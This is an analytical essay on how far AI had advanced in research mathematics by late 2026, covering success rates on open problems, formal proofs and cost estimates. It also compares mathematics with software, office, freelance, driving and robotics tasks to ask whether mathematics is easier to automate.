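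AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean from the start. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, it solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. Aarhus University, where one of the system's co-authors works, puts the typical cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each Erdős problem cost $300 to attempt, whether or not it was solved, the total was about $12,000 per solved problem.

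The 353 "problems" were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine successes concern seven problems, and that AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved only four of them. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that Gemini selected the integer-sequence conjectures from a set of 2,649, picking about 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proving. The 8.9% is therefore the success rate on conjectures that an AI model had chosen as suitable for AI.

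### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom used to criticise people who treated his website as a benchmark, because its problems range from famous conjectures to forgotten questions. In August 2026 he picked 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting still open. If a person solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

With Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. The models had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean without internet access or human help, within a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. At $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting its failed attempts.

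Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. One was Problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of 2, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

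The repeated attempts suggest that GPT-6 Astra can solve some of these problems but not most of them. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it made 172 attempts at 56 of the others and solved none. If each of those 172 attempts had an independent 3% chance of success, we would expect about five successes, and the chance of none would be about 0.5%. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

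Success rates are much higher when people already know that a short proof exists. In the second round of First Proof, the contributors had already solved all ten problems but had not published the solutions. The organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty referees reviewed the answers without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that passed.

### Unit distances, polynomials and fluids

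None of these rates includes the results that made headlines in the middle of 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others. If you shrink the grid so that five steps make one unit, that number rises to 12, because a point 3 steps across and 4 steps up is also exactly 5 steps away. Bloom says that this problem, unlike many that AI had solved before, was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers. He calls this solution and two others of the same kind a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

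In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, any polynomial transformation that passes a certain test at every point can be undone by another polynomial transformation. Alpöge's example has three variables. Checking such an example takes little more than algebra. The transformation has to pass the test but send two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo.

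In September, OpenAI's system showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November, in which the equations break down without any outside force acting on the fluid.

### OpenAI's October release

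On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 attempts, a success rate of about 9%. Because the number of attempts is known, these results are more useful for judging AI's abilities than any of the famous proofs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, the success rate is about 6%.

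People seem to have done little of the work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these results, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts contained.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. The model made about 17 attempts for every full solution. If the failures cost as much as the successes, a full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, a range that includes the $10,000 from Bloom's 68 conjectures.

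Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized the main results of about 300 of the 719 papers, or 42%. But the code for about 38 papers does not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean has checked the main theorems of closer to a third. Within two days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 719 is a very low error rate, but nobody could have read more than a small part of the release in two days. An error in one paper can also affect others. For example, the model's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers in the release.

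The table puts these rates side by side.

| Test | Problems or statements attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 13, of which 4 apparently new | 1.9%, or 0.6% for new results |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's 68 conjectures | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |
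| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 | 70% |

AI's success rate rose only modestly between December 2025 and October 2026, but its results became more significant. Aletheia's new results were too minor to publish separately, while GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that had been open for 95 years. People give stronger systems harder problems, so the success rate can stay in single digits however much the systems improve. Measuring the improvement would require running successive models on the same problems. Adamczewski and Bloom did this, and four older models scored zero.

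### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results was about the Riemann hypothesis itself. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. Mathematicians had never been able to rule out zeros in any part of the strip with a fixed width. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. Those two regions make up a quarter of the strip. OpenAI included a Lean proof.

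Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis and a generalization to a related family of functions. OpenAI had used single prompts, whereas Alpöge and Claude worked repeatedly over months under expert guidance, according to a Quanta report summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge is a number theorist, so the proof is strong evidence of what AI can do with such an expert, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone. We also can't calculate a success rate, because we don't know how many other famous problems people at Anthropic tried in the same way.

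The proof is almost certainly correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and that several checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results.

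Explaining the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Michael Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to the argument within two days, with the help of three AI systems. The draft still reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no Lean version, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

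### How many famous problems have fallen

Measuring what share of the important open problems AI has solved requires a list chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on AI's results. djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. The previous record for a single year was four. More of these problems were resolved in those six months than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 68 times as fast.

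Counting mentions means nobody has to judge which problems are important, but it favours old problems and fields that publish a lot of papers. A problem that many papers mention may also be useful without being especially hard.

Other lists also show a jump, though its size varies. With Claude's help, Christina Pagel counted solutions to problems on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none involving AI, and 13 in 2026, all involving AI. That is only about a fourfold increase, and one of the 13 is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which no proof checker could confirm.

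Leech and colleagues compared the October release with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). The release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. I put less weight on this figure than on djbinder's because language models ranked the problems, by comparing pairs and judging which was more important.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Many people believe that AI's successes in mathematics are mostly counterexamples, and Patel accepted a version of this when he named counterexamples among the things AI does best. If it were true, the record would be much weaker evidence that AI can prove theorems, because a system can find a counterexample by trying a great many candidates.

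The belief was reasonable in the summer of 2026. Gowers observed in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved had been settled by counterexamples. His examples were the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in group theory, and a problem in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that any large enough structure must contain.

The larger counts, however, don't support the idea that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among 372 results in the October release, or 21%. The two counts overlap because some of the October results concern much-discussed problems.

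Chance is unlikely to explain why all four of Gowers's examples are counterexamples. If one AI result in five is a counterexample, four results picked at random would all be counterexamples only once in 625 tries. AI may have become better at proofs after August. Counterexamples may also attract more attention, because refuting a conjecture that everybody believed is more surprising than confirming it. And mathematicians who expect a conjecture to be true spend little time looking for exceptions, which leaves more for AI to find.

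The counts also depend on what one calls a counterexample, which Gowers shows is not always obvious. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, he found a number beyond which there are no exceptions, and this number is a counterexample to the claim that the exceptions never end. But nobody would describe his theorem that way, because all the work went into proving something about every large enough odd number.

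One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions is also hard to classify. Problem 74 is about colouring the dots of a graph, which is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was extremely close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the finite parts are close enough to needing two, the whole graph never needs more than three. Adamczewski and Bloom record this as a disproof by counterexample, but most of the work was proving a statement about all graphs of a certain kind. Classifying such results differently would make the share of counterexamples even smaller.

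### Formalizing known proofs

AI also took on much larger formalization projects in 2026. In June, *LeanMarathon* reported formalizing seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle, the commercial system used for comparison in *LeanMarathon*, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Three months later, Anthropic's AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code, about 480 times as many, although line count is a crude measure because AI can write long-winded code. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize the same theorem started in 2024 with five years of funding, and its first goal was only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

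In October, Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company says dozens of AI agents did the work, directed by its staff, and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

These projects provide little evidence about whether AI can discover proofs, but they allow a better comparison with human effort than open problems do. People have formalized large proofs before and can estimate the work involved, but nobody knows how long people would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

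### Which meanings of "easier" the results bear on

The results are most relevant to the first meaning of "easier", that machines did something at an earlier date. They show that AI began to solve famous open problems in 2026. Judging whether mathematics came first also requires knowing when AI can do comparable work in another field.

Two of the meanings of "easier to automate" concern effort, and the available figures provide only part of what is needed to assess them. The computing for a full solution to an open problem costs roughly thousands of dollars, but that excludes what companies spent on developing the models. We also don't know from this figure how much effort people would have needed to solve the same problem. Formalization comes closest to providing a measure of that human effort.

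The results are weakest as evidence of how much of mathematics machines can do, because in nearly every case a person had already chosen the question. None of them alone shows how mathematics compares with other work. An AI with a 9% success rate on open problems could have a 5% or 95% success rate on a company's accounts, and someone would have to test it on the accounts to find out.

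## How mathematics compares with other work on common measures

OpenAI has tested AI on work from 44 occupations, including accounting, and METR has put mathematics contests, programming and driving on one scale. Studies like these can show whether AI is further ahead in mathematics than in other work, but only if the tasks from each field are about equally hard for people, equally well specified and equally typical of the whole job. None fully meets these conditions.

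### Mathematics, software and driving on one scale

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method for software. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

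p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- p(t) is the probability that the agent completes it.
- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- h is the time horizon, since p(t) is one half when t = h.

Few other fields have such careful timings. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a METR study from July 2025, therefore relied largely on published benchmark scores and rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. Suppose that half the tasks in a benchmark take people 1 minute, the other half take 16 minutes, and k = 1. An agent with a horizon of 4 minutes would succeed on 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, which averages to 50%. An overall score of 50% therefore implies a horizon of 4 minutes, and a score of 65% implies a horizon of about 10 minutes.

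The fields listed in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) included mathematics contests, scientific questions, computer use, questions about videos, autonomous driving and simulated robotics. Driving doesn't divide neatly into tasks, so METR looked at how long Tesla's self-driving software ran before the driver had to take over. If takeovers come at random, once an hour on average, about half of 42-minute drives will pass without one, so the horizon is 42 minutes.

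| Kind of work | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions and software | About 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Depends on which takeovers count | About 20 months |

Mathematics was therefore roughly level with software. Both were far ahead of computer use, which means reading menus and clicking buttons on a screen as an office worker does. When the horizon for software was about 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use was only 1 to 2.5 minutes. Closing that gap takes five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Todd estimates about the same lag for tasks that are harder to check.

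The mathematics in this comparison was a small and unusually tidy part of the subject. One test imitated the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A system gets full marks for the right number without having to prove it. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says that contest problems call for a very limited set of techniques, while in research "you try everything".

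The computer tasks were simple too, but closer to what people do at work. *Where's my ten minute AGI* describes one of the benchmarks, OSWorld, on which people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded 73% of the time. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version of OSWorld, against 72.4% for people. AI can therefore catch up quickly on tasks that take people a couple of minutes, but these results don't show how well it would do on a whole afternoon of such work.

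A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of computer use, most of the gap between 2 minutes and 100 minutes was in the range where difficulty rises slowly, which would help explain why AI caught up so fast on OSWorld.

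The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error went one way in mathematics and the other way in computer use, the ratio between them would be wrong by a factor of about 5. An error of that size could not explain the gap of 40 to 100 times between them, but it could explain the differences between mathematics, science questions and software, which are mostly within a factor of four.

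### Longer tasks in 2026

METR's time horizon for software was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the length more loosely as about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about 10 in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, which would multiply it by about 3.3 in a year.

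Horizons for individual models are much less certain than this trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates about 38 hours for the same model on a different set of programming tasks, but it relies on language models' estimates of how long those tasks take people.

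The most recent horizon for mathematics is shorter. Project Euler is a website of puzzles that usually require some mathematics and a short program, and each has a single numerical answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares AI systems with strong human solvers and finds that the systems solve half of the puzzles that take people a few hours. For most models, the chance of success falls exponentially with human time. If a model solves half of the three-hour puzzles, we would expect it to solve a quarter of the six-hour ones and 80% of those that take about 58 minutes.

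These figures put mathematics well behind software partly because the two sets of results differ in date and in how the human times were obtained. The Project Euler results date from June and METR's from November, and at the new rate a horizon grows about 2.6-fold in five months. METR timed professionals who were new to each project, so it says its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work. People who have already solved hundreds of Project Euler puzzles are quick at them, and using their times makes the AI systems' horizon look shorter.

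Formalization would give the opposite result. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years, or 40,000 hours. If people would have needed as long to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, AI has completed a formalization task at least 1,000 times as long as METR's software horizon. METR wouldn't count it that way, because it treats a task that splits into independent pieces as only as long as its pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A large formalization splits into thousands of smaller results, although someone has to choose definitions that make them fit together. We could therefore defend almost any horizon between a few hours and many years.

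In November METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a horizon or a growth rate.

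Even ordinary technical work looks harder for AI when it comes from someone's actual job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares how AI performs on tasks from staff at OpenAI and Google with how METR's measurements predict it would perform. At 80% reliability, the expected time horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the expected horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and some of the tasks may be impossible. But even if the ratios are off by a factor of a few, a large gap would remain. AI's performance might drop just as much between contest problems and a mathematician's vague requests, but nobody has measured that.

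### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, is the broadest comparison of AI with professionals. It takes the occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. An accountant's task might be to prepare an audit sample from a spreadsheet, and a nurse's to write a care plan. Other members of each profession then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

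Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from autumn 2025. The graders judged its work as good as the expert's or better in just under 48% of comparisons. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. By this measure, AI was doing much professional work to a professional standard several months before it solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

That is a less serious problem for the claim that mathematics is easier to automate than it would be if GDPval's tasks were typical of these jobs. OpenAI chose occupations in which people work mostly at a computer. Each task came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the AI had only one attempt, with no client to question or persuade. An accountant's hardest problem may be discovering that a client has left a bank account out of the files, which GDPval doesn't test. Someone had already decided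 exactly what to ask for in each task, an advantage that mathematical problems usually have too.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported almost the opposite result in the same autumn. It tested AI systems on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including product animations, architectural plans and small video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each system received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and by early 2026 the best score was still only around 4%.

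Differences in length explain little of the gap between 48% and 2.5%. GDPval tasks took an expert about seven hours on average, and freelance projects took 29. On METR's curve with k = 1, a 48% success rate at seven hours implies 18% at 29 hours. The median freelance project took about half as long as the average, so the expected score would be even higher.

The kind of work probably matters more. Many of the projects involved video, sound or three-dimensional models, which a language model can't inspect as easily as text. The projects also had to be complete. A missing room would make an architectural plan unacceptable, whereas a GDPval report with a small omission might still be better than the expert's. The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better test of whether AI can replace a freelancer, but it covers a narrower range of work, with few accounting, legal or management jobs.

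To compare mathematics with either benchmark, we need problems that a mathematician has met and solved in the course of ordinary work. First Proof comes closest. AI scored seven out of ten in its second round, which is lower than GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval, but these figures don't establish which field is ahead. The difference means little with so few problems. A proof has to be correct, while a GDPval answer only has to be as good as one expert's. First Proof also counted the best of several answers, which helps the AI.

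AI's success rates of 3% to 9% on open problems are not comparable with its scores on these benchmarks, because professionals had completed every task in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but nobody had solved the open problems. Legal work has no long list of precisely stated tasks on which everyone has given up, so a lawyer has few opportunities to succeed where every other lawyer has failed. We might therefore find it harder to notice if AI became much better than every lawyer.

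### Seeing and moving

Some of AI models' clearest remaining weaknesses are in tasks people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, adapted from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

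The easy questions came from known failures, so they exaggerate how often models go wrong in everyday use, and an 86% score on them doesn't show that AI is worse at seeing than at mathematics in general. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involved images. But people usually answer such questions in seconds. If human time were a complete measure of difficulty, a model that can do programming work that takes a person a day would almost never miss one.

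Small error rates also matter more in some jobs than in others. Suppose stacking a shelf requires 50 visual judgements and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it will stack the shelf without a mistake only 22% of the time. A model searching for a proof can make thousands of mistakes and discard them before anyone sees the result.

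In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested movement directly by having general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on these tasks could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

Most people could do such tasks with their own bodies, so 61% is poor next to the models' results in mathematics. But companies have trained these models far more on mathematics and code than on controlling robots, and a system built for robotics might do much better. On the other hand, a simulation leaves out slippery floors and worn motors, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. Ten tasks are also a tiny sample of what a cleaner or a builder does. The test is good evidence that general-purpose models are much worse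 at movement than at mathematics, but weak evidence about how hard physical work would be to automate with systems designed for it.

Driving is the best example of physical work that companies have made a long and expensive effort to automate. METR's doubling time for Tesla's driving software was 20 months, several times longer than for mathematics or software work. This may be partly because driving software already worked most of the time. It still has to learn to handle rare situations, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each further doubling requires it to handle even rarer ones.

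### Use at work and expected job losses

AI use is a separate measure. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. By late November the share was about half, according to Quanta Magazine.

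The two figures of about 25% are hard to compare. A company with 500 employees counts as using AI if one department does, while a preprint usually has only a few authors. Preprints may also acknowledge AI more often because mathematicians have come to expect such acknowledgments, even if AI use hasn't grown as much. Epoch AI found that only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

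The speed of the change is more informative. Acknowledgements rose sixfold in four months, while use at work in general has risen gradually. A mathematician can try a new model the same afternoon, whereas a bank has to consider security, regulators and its existing software. Mathematics may therefore be easier to change even where it is no easier to automate. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. This reflects how slowly companies reorganise more than what the models can do.

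Young mathematicians are worried about their careers. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. That share might be higher now, because almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its results on 6 October, and all of them before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. It might also be lower among mathematicians who didn't respond, if the most worried were the keenest to answer.

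The survey is good evidence that AI has changed how these researchers see their future, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can do. Someone's chance of staying can fall because universities hire fewer people, competition gets tougher, or they stop enjoying the work and leave. Hiring committees have long judged young mathematicians mainly by their papers. If anyone can produce a good paper with AI, a committee may not be able to tell who is talented, even if AI can't do any of a mathematician's other work.

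Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to respond by relying more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring. They expect AI to change what mathematicians do without making them obsolete. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and AI proving major theorems would not reduce the number of engineering students who need calculus.

A job can also survive when machines do its central task better than anyone. Computers play far better chess and Go than people, but professionals still compete for prizes and audiences. djbinder suggests that Go after AlphaGo is perhaps the closest precedent for what is happening to mathematicians, but notes that Go players can keep competing with each other however good the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved. Telephone operators had no audience, and automation eliminated nearly all their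 jobs. Similar degrees of automation have had opposite effects on employment, so we can't infer the effect from the degree.

### What machines mastered before research mathematics

Machines took over many other skilled activities before research mathematics. Before electronic computers, organisations employed rooms full of people to do calculations by hand, and those jobs had largely disappeared by the 1970s. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one, about a decade before AI began to solve famous open mathematical problems.

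Automation also came earlier to translation. Google said in 2016 that its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, which would take 40 million professional translators working at 2,500 words a day each. Much of the output was below professional standard, and people mostly used it for text that nobody would have paid to translate. But machine translation improved, and by the early 2020s companies were using it for many routine texts, such as product listings and support pages, often with little or no editing. Literary and legal translation still needed people.

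This history refutes the claim that mathematics was the first intellectual work to be automated, and the broader claim that it is easier to automate than any other activity. It doesn't refute the claim that proving theorems is easier to automate than most work. Hilton uses chess and Go as precedents for his argument. Translation fits that argument less well, because no program can reliably tell whether a translation is good. Its developers instead had the advantage of an enormous supply of human-translated text.

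The dates also depend on how we define each activity. Machines took over calculation, which is part of mathematics, decades before they could play good chess. They can already do casual translation and have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, but they may prove it before they can translate a contract to a standard that a court would accept.

### The ranking that survives

The tasks vary so much that only large differences are reliable. Mathematics and programming are in the leading group when a problem is precise and a program can check the answer. The mid-2025 time horizons were too close to show which of the two was ahead, and the 2026 figures come from tasks and human times that are too different to compare. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress had sped up on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in these two fields.

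AI is almost as good at producing office documents from complete instructions as it is at mathematics, and perhaps equally good. Its results on full freelance projects are much lower, although they are older, and people still do better on the few tests of judgement. General-purpose models are even weaker at controlling a body. In mid-2025, AI was far worse at using a computer through its screen than at mathematics. It has since matched people on short computer tasks, but we don't have comparable results for long ones.

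Most of this evidence ranks kinds of task, and every job contains several kinds. An accountant reconciling two complete ledgers is doing one of the kinds of task ranked easiest to automate, while a mathematician choosing which of three research programmes to pursue for the next five years is relying on judgement. None of these studies measured what share of either job AI could do, so they don't show which profession is easier to automate as a whole.

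Mathematics is clearly ahead on one other measure. AI has repeatedly solved mathematical problems that every expert who tried had failed to solve, whereas the best results for office work show only that AI matches or beats individual professionals. Mathematics leads partly because office work lacks similar problems, but programming and the sciences have many hard problems that experts want solved, so the lead is probably real, at least for proving statements that someone else has chosen.

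## Whether checking explains the lead

If computers learn fastest where they can check answers, we would expect AI's lead in proving statements that someone else has chosen. But other explanations also predict this lead, and they have different implications for other work. If mathematics leads only because companies worked harder on it, accounting will catch up once they work equally hard on accounting.

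### Effort, textbooks and evolution

AI companies had good reasons to choose mathematics. Sam Altman's slides already included an Olympiad gold medal when he pitched OpenAI to investors in 2021, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three OpenAI researchers. Companies also came to compare new models by their scores on mathematics tests, starting with primary-school sums and moving to harder and harder contests. In The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, the MIT mathematician Drew Sutherland says companies chose mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence.

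In announcing its result on unit distances, OpenAI (2026) calls mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" because the problems are precise and people can check possible proofs. If companies worked on mathematics for that reason, easy checking caused their effort. Effort explains the lead separately from checking only to the extent that companies had other motives, such as prestige.

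The effort aimed specifically at mathematics was also sometimes small. OpenAI's core Olympiad team of three people made its final push in two months. One of them, Noam Brown, says his earlier projects on poker and the board game Diplomacy took years. His colleague Jerry Tworek says the model received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). But the team relied on a training system that many others had built, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of that training was mathematics.

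The written record of mathematics is another possible explanation for the lead. A textbook often has the question, the reasoning and the answer on the same page. A company's accounts contain the final figures, but leave out most of the phone calls and decisions behind them. A model that learns by imitation therefore has much better examples to follow in mathematics. However, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) names training data as one of the things holding AI back in mathematics.

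A good written record helps explain how models became competent at mathematics, but not how they solved problems that none of its contributors could solve. Law also has an enormous written record, with millions of judgments, contracts and commentaries, yet the best model still fails most of Harvey's legal tasks.

The evolutionary explanation comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. If he was right that abstract thought is hard for people mainly because it is so recent, proving theorems may be a bit like long multiplication, which is difficult for people but takes very little computation. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra makes the related point that people expect an AI that wins at chess or solves hard mathematics to be amazing, and then it has less impact than they expected. He thinks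 this pattern could mean there is still no superintelligence in 2036, though he considers that unlikely.

Moravec's argument helps explain why AI is better at mathematics than at folding laundry, but not why it would be better at mathematics than at tax law, since evolution prepared people for neither.

### Gold medals without Lean

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad provided a rough natural experiment. Several companies attempted the same six problems, but some of their systems wrote proofs in Lean and others wrote in ordinary prose. The developers disclosed the following about training:

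| System | Form of proof | Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Lean, with a separate geometry program | Reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not | 4 by the deadline, 5 in the end |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean, with a separate geometry program | Learned from proofs that it had found in Lean | 5 |
| OpenAI's model | Prose | General reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check | 5 |
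| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Prose | Reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving | 5 |

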